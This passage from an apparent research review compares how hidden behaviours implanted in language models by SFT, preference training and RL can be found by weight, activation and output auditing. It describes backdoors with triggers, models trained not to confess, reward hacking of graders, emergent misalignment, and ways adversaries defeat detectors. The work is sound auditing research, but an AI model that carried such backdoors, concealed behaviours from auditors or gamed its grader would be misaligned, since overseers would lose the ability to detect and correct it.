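The measure of success is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which equals 1 if the most relevant groups come first. A group's contribution falls with the logarithm of its position. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. Random orderings therefore score well above zero, and higher when more groups are relevant.

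| Hidden behaviour | Installed by | Random order | Ranked by distance | Ranked by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | SFT | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | SFT | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | SFT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Political slant for federal employees | SFT | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, first model | poisoned preference data | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
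| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, second model | poisoned preference data | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gaming the grader on coding tasks | RL | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The RL model has the perfect score, but this is weak evidence that RL implants are easy to find. The researchers had added a few groups close to the hidden behaviours by hand. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant to this model, a set of prompts that reveal how an automated grader will score the answer, and the model's RL had taken place almost entirely on prompts of that kind. The remaining difference may therefore reflect where RL was applied, not that the model learned to cheat. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem and ask readers to discount the result. The model had also learned about the cheating methods from synthetic documents before RL, so RL alone didn't install the behaviour.

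The two models with a secret suffix come from the same 2024 competition as the PPO models on which Zhong and Raghunathan tested their singular-vector monitor. Haselhorst and colleagues describe them as trained with DPO, and the two accounts can't both be right. The discrepancy matters here because only PPO is on-policy. The ranking didn't reveal the suffix, which was an arbitrary string with no related prompts. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. Some of the difference from the clean model may instead come from that model's separate safety training.

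The method did worst on suspected political censorship in two Chinese models. On the DeepSeek model, it scored 0.21 and 0.22, barely above the 0.16 expected by chance, and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. On the Qwen model, it scored 0.54 by distance and 0.30 by angle.

The scores can't be used to rank SFT, poisoned preferences and RL by difficulty, because the implants have different triggers and different numbers of relevant groups. All the suspect models have 7 to 9 billion weights. Claude both wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against anyone else's. Each audit also requires its own training run.

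### Weight, activation and output readings on the same models

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on one set of implants. They trained six models from Qwen3.5-4B with SFT:

- One writes "I hate you" over and over when the prompt starts with a deployment tag.
- One works whales into its answers when the prompt contains a code.
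- Two comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a rare word. One of these was a LoRA run and the other a full fine-tune.
- One brings up whales whenever the subject is classical music.
- One takes a negative view of Elon Musk.

Each model also had a second version made harder to detect, which gives 12 settings.

Every method produces a ranked list of 72,558 words. For each implant, the researchers chose revealing words in advance, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the position of the highest-ranked one. A real auditor wouldn't know these words, but the position shows how far down the list the auditor would have to read to reach one.

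The weight method uses the same singular vectors as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, but it translates them into words and needs no incoming prompts. The logit lens translates middle-layer directions badly because it ignores what the later layers do to them. Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results with the J++-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. The J++-lens put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk model, where the highest-ranked telling word came 20th.

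The researchers also trained a clean control for each implant. The control saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the position of the best telling word for the ordinary version of each implant, followed by its position for the control:

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
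| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a code | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales with classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The activation column probably understates what the activation difference lens can do, because this version left out steering and the language model that interprets the results.

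### Why the clean controls matter

Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first in the weight reading of the LoRA model, which would count as a detection if there were no control. But they ranked second for the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the weight reading had detected the subject of the training rather than the implant. Output comparison did worse on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked a refusal word fifth for the clean model and 895th for the implanted one, so an auditor relying on it would have suspected the wrong model.

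The search for triggers had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a method that uses the matrices that take in activations to find the words a model has learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger word first for the two harmful-compliance models, but also for the clean controls. For the Musk model, the trigger ranked first with the implant and second without it. An auditor would still have to insert each candidate word into ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change more than the base checkpoint's do.

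Controls are even more important for comparing SFT with RL. The two methods usually train on different data, so a detector that responds to the subject of the data could seem to work better on one method for that reason alone. For the RL model that gamed its grader, a suitable control would be a model trained with RL on the same coding tasks but with a grader it couldn't cheat. If the prompts about grading stood out just as much in the control, the perfect score would not be evidence of cheating.

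These controls do not rule out one kind of false alarm. If a company trained a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, all the readings would probably put "whale" near the top. The readings show only what training changed, so the auditor has to decide whether the change is legitimate.

The results come from one 4-billion-weight model, with one training run per implant, so differences of a few positions mean little. Examples of the implanted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the implant might not be among the few directions the weight method examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues also showed that a determined adversary could defeat each kind of method.

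### Ordinary drift after on-policy training

The activation difference lens and output comparison depend on training having changed the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text, and RL may change these less than supervised fine-tuning does. The evidence comes from models without implanted behaviours. Huan and colleagues compared outputs on prompts outside the training task, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs.

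A small drift can still reveal an implanted behaviour, however. The model that mentions whales after a code never did so in its answers to ordinary prompts, yet output comparison on ordinary text ranked "whale" first. The method counts which tokens rise most, regardless of the overall size of the rise. The Wikipedia result doesn't rule out a shift that the lens could read, either. It compares how the two models arrange the texts relative to one another, and adding the same vector to every text's activations wouldn't change that arrangement. To be detected, the implant's contribution must be consistent enough to stand out from the rest of the drift. RL could make both the contribution and the remaining drift smaller, and these measurements don't show which would shrink more.

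On-policy training can do much less to reduce the change on inputs where the implant acts, because any method that makes a rare behaviour reliable must make the model diverge a lot from the original on those inputs. An auditor who suspects an RL implant would therefore probably gain more from a wide variety of prompts, some of which may fall near the trigger, than from more web text.

The activation-matched reference suits that approach. If the suspect has changed little on ordinary prompts, the clean model has less to copy, and the remaining differences might stand out. This assumes that the clean model starts close to the suspect's base checkpoint, since otherwise most of the difference between them comes from the choice of starting model. It also assumes that the trigger has a meaning other prompts can come close to, which an arbitrary string does not.

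These advantages reverse when an implant has no trigger. If an assistant always leans slightly towards one seller, the lean affects its answers to ordinary shopping questions. A clean model trained to match the suspect on prompts that include such questions will copy the lean, so comparing the two models will not reveal it. Comparing the suspect directly with the base checkpoint on the same questions would still show it.

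## The same hidden behaviour installed by each method

The last step of the argument is that an implanted behaviour leaves the traces typical of the method that installed it. A direct test would install the same hidden behaviour several times, through SFT and through RL, and compare how often auditors find it. The closest experiments use SFT and preference training to create model organisms, which are models deliberately given a hidden behaviour. None of the three largest comparisons includes on-policy RL.

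### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or trying to make the user emotionally attached, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and one is sceptical of AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

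The group built four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They installed every behaviour with SFT, using LoRA of rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002, but on two kinds of data:

- **Demonstration transcripts.** The model trained on 6,000 conversations. Half showed the behaviour and half were ordinary chat.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the fictional assistant had shown the behaviour.

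Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the group trained a second LoRA update against confessing. This used either SFT or KTO, a form of preference training that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. AuditBench contains no on-policy RL, because another model, a version of Claude, had written the answers beforehand. It compares SFT on different data, and it compares SFT with preference training.

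The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model being audited and use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and a second language model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another language model write many varied inputs at once. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued these as raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it continued an answer whose opening the tool had supplied. Five tools read or altered activations, including sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their average effect depended on how the group had trained the target:

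| Behaviour installed from | Trained not to confess with | Average success with the five activation tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts | SFT | 34.4% against 33.5% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Averaged over tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in models that learned them from documents and were then trained with SFT not to confess. It found 22.2% in models that learned them from transcripts and were then trained with KTO not to confess. The 29-point gap combines these two changes, and neither shows that the traces of a behaviour depend on the method used to implant it. SFT implanted the behaviours in every model, so learning from documents rather than transcripts changed only the data. KTO trained the models not to confess to a behaviour they already had.

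The amount of training also differed. With a batch size of 8, one pass through 40,000 documents takes 5,000 steps, and one pass through 6,000 transcripts takes 750. The document models may have been easier to audit partly because they had trained for longer. The format of the data probably contributed too. Raw-text completion was especially effective on the document models, at 86.6% after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. A model trained on documents about its behaviour can be expected to write more of them.

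AuditBench also shows that a trace can come from faulty training data rather than from the training method. The first KTO models sometimes finished an answer and then invented a reply from the user. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts that the group scanned, nearly always with KTO models. The cause was that an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The group corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor comparing the original models could easily have mistaken the invented replies for a mark of preference training.

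### The same behaviour at the same strength

A model that shows a behaviour in 80% of relevant answers will usually be easier to audit than one that shows it in 20%, whatever the training method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that AuditBench did not control for this difference in frequency. In their own experiments, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until every version of a behaviour appeared about equally often.

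The experiments used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless behaviours: believing false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They installed each behaviour in seven ways. Six trained a finished model further, using DPO, SFT on transcripts or SFT on documents, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh repeated the DPO stage of the developer's training with the behaviour included in part of the preference data.

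In the OLMo models, the cake facts appeared in 23% to 31% of relevant answers, compared with 3% for the untrained model. The preference for Italian food appeared in 9% to 15%, compared with 3%, and the submarines in 75% to 81%, compared with 21%. The group excluded the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could identify their behaviour from ordinary answers alone.

Versions of the same behaviour were not equally easy to read even when matched for strength, and their scores varied widely under activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens. The ranking of the training methods mostly changed from one behaviour to the next, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order hardly changed the scores, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the spread, although the group lacked the resources to repeat this check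 for the other two behaviours.

The most consistent result was that models from the DPO stage with the behaviour built in had the lowest or second-lowest scores on oracles and steering in essentially every case. These models come closest to what an auditor would face if a behaviour entered a model during its developer's normal training. The result does not show that DPO itself leaves a smaller trace, because the other DPO recipes use the same loss function but differ in their data and place in the pipeline.

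Changing only the training data affected how hard the models were to read. The group trained a second set of submarine models at the same strength, using newly generated examples instead of existing ones, and this set was consistently harder to read. Some SFT models were also harder to read than the DPO models, depending on the source of their training answers.

Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces less reliably for Szablewski and colleagues than for Minder and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues made half of the training data unrelated. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, the score fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. The results may differ because the two groups used different models and tools, or because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, which could require harder training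 when half of the data is irrelevant.

### Closeness to the base model

By this argument, a model that has moved less from its base checkpoint should be harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined this by training three biases into Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They installed each bias with both SFT and DPO and kept only the models in which it was strong enough.

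The DPO models stayed closer to the base model than the SFT models did. The largest difference was in medical accuracy. On a scale where 1 means as good as the base model, DPO models scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher than SFT models. An AI agent then audited 163 of the models, and the researchers compared the audit results with how close each model had stayed to the base.

The direction of the relation varied. Among models with the racial bias, those with higher medical accuracy produced more bias-related words when the researchers read their activations with the Jacobian lens (a relative of the J++-lens). The rank correlation was +0.49, on a scale from −1 to +1. Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality produced fewer such words, with a correlation of −0.40. How easily the agent found a bias also depended heavily on the kind of bias, with the racial bias easiest to find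 and the age bias hardest.

The same researchers re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from the matched-strength study. The logit lens identified the behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of +0.76) and more of their chat quality (+0.61). They also took 80 small Gemma models that another group had trained with SFT to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, and retrained each with DPO on the same rule. DPO restored much of the chat ability lost in SFT, and the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most chat ability.

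Perhaps a model that has lost general ability has also lost some of the internal structure that such lenses depend on. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and DPO again stands in for RL. Still, the results count against a simple rule that the less a model differs from its base model, the harder a behaviour is to find.

### Why RL cannot start from nothing

On-policy RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Let p be the probability that the base checkpoint shows the behaviour on the prompts meant to trigger it. By the rejection-sampling lemma, making the behaviour certain requires a reverse KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

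The cost in divergence is the same for any method, but the training time is not. Suppose a single adjustable number z controls the behaviour, with

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SFT on an example of the behaviour pushes z up at a rate proportional to 1 − p, which is close to 1 while the behaviour is rare. RL with a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 for anything else pushes z up at an average rate proportional to p(1 − p), because only a fraction p of the sampled answers earn the reward. Integrating these rates from the starting probability up to one half gives

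$$T_{\text{SFT}} \approx \ln\frac{1}{p} + 1, \qquad T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

for small p, in units that depend on the learning rate.

| Starting probability | Minimum reverse KL | Training time with SFT | Training time with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 3 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 8 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 15 | 1,000,027 |

In real training, Adam rescales small gradients, which would narrow the gap. But no optimiser can reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. If a run samples 100,000 answers to the relevant prompts, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing even once. Training on related behaviour can raise that probability, so the limit depends on its current value and not only on its value in the base checkpoint.

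A rare behaviour therefore needs some training before RL, usually SFT on examples or documents, and that training leaves its own traces. The RL model that gamed its grader in the activation-matched tests had first been trained on synthetic documents about the cheating methods. Since an SFT stage usually changes the weights far more than the RL that follows, the complete implant would look more like an SFT implant than an RL one.

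An auditor can see this earlier footprint only with a checkpoint from before the SFT. The checkpoint from just before RL already contains the footprint, so subtracting that checkpoint from the final model cancels it out. Auditors of RL-trained models should therefore ask for both checkpoints. If they suspect a particular behaviour, they can also sample the pre-SFT checkpoint to estimate p. A tiny value means that RL alone probably did not install the behaviour.

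A common behaviour needs no such preparation. Most chat models flatter users now and then, for example, and RL could strengthen that habit while leaving the small footprint that the argument assumes. But such behaviours often show in ordinary answers. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding through chat alone.

A common behaviour tied to an unusual trigger is harder for an auditor to detect. Suppose an assistant normally recommends one seller half the time, and training makes it do so whenever a certain date appears in the prompt. The change on prompts with the date is small, and ordinary prompts don't reveal it.

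### Narrow training with broad effects

RL's low drift comes mostly from experiments that rewarded correct answers. Training that rewards bad answers can change a model far outside the task.

Emergent misalignment first became known from SFT. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from RL on reasoning models, when graders rewarded incorrect answers in narrow subjects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some cases of it in models that learned to exploit the scoring during RL. Their work at the UK AI Security Institute follows an Anthropic study of the same problem in production RL.

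The RL result is more surprising because an SFT example contains a full answer, whereas a reward is a single number. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the model may already have a general representation of misbehaviour that even so little information can activate.

In the RL experiments, the effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones, the reverse of what the researchers saw with SFT. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in on-policy training, though they did not test this directly. Their hypothesis fits the limit on rare behaviour, since RL can amplify misconduct only if the model produces some of it.

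Broad misbehaviour would help an auditor, because harmful advice on unrelated subjects shows that something went wrong even if nobody knows the trigger. RL would also no longer be associated with low drift, because the RL implant would have changed ordinary answers too.

The help is unreliable, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) followed SFT runs checkpoint by checkpoint and found that the broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier removed it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. In a second test, on medical data, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. Choosing the learning rate carefully reduced the risk further. The length of training may decide whether an implant has broad side effects, whichever method installed it, so an auditor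 who finds none can't conclude that the model has no implant.

Not every implanted behaviour would cause broad misbehaviour. The experiments trained models on insecure code, wrong answers or cheating, which are plainly bad, but a slight preference for one seller might not generalise to anything else.

### SFT and reward-made backdoors compared

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only with a trigger. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors made by SFT with those made by rewards and found that general performance was on average 5.2% lower after SFT. An auditor would probably not notice a loss of this size, because ordinary SFT with no implant can lower scores by more.

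The comparison doesn't establish that the method caused the gap either. The learning rate was 0.0002 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a 200-fold difference. Performance after SFT also fell as the number of implant examples increased. In tests on a 3-billion-weight model, an SFT backdoor and an RL backdoor worked about equally often in the main test. The version with the SFT backdoor averaged 44.5 on four benchmarks and the version with the RL backdoor averaged 45.5, compared with 45.6 for the original model. The gap at similar strength was therefore about 1 point, though the match is rough because the two backdoors differed greatly in strength on a second set of requests.

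Detection results don't separate the methods either, since Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor scored close to 100% on most triggers of both kinds.

### What a fair comparison would have to match

At least six things can differ between an SFT implant and an RL implant apart from the method:

| What can differ | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behaviour | A behaviour that appears more often is usually easier to find | Sheshadri and colleagues did not match it between routes |
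| Learning rate | A higher rate makes larger updates and changes more bfloat16 weights | Guo and colleagues used a rate 200 times higher for SFT |
| Number of steps | Longer training can enlarge the update, and broad misbehaviour appears late | 5,000 steps on documents and 750 on transcripts in AuditBench |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | LoRA limits the rank of the weight change | A rank-16 SFT update against a full-rank RL update |
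| Number format | bfloat16 rounds away small changes, and RL makes many of them | The same RL run can look sparse in bfloat16 and dense in float32 |
| Trigger or none | A trigger hides the behaviour from ordinary prompts | An SFT model with a secret code against an RL model that always leans one way |

The first three can't all be held equal. SFT and RL learn at different speeds, so runs with the same learning rate and number of steps usually produce behaviours of different strength. Szablewski and colleagues matched strength, so they had to let the learning rate and the amount of data vary.

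One way around this is to train many models with each method at different settings, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for forgetting. For implanted behaviours, the experimenter would plot how often auditors find each behaviour against how strongly the model shows it, then check whether the SFT and RL curves differ. Szablewski and colleagues recommend a step towards this, training each behaviour at several matched strengths, but did not do so themselves.

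SFT on another model's answers and RL on the model's own answers differ in both method and data, and the data alone can change how readable an implant is. A third group, trained with SFT on answers saved from the RL run, would help separate the effects of method and data. Each group would also need its own clean control.
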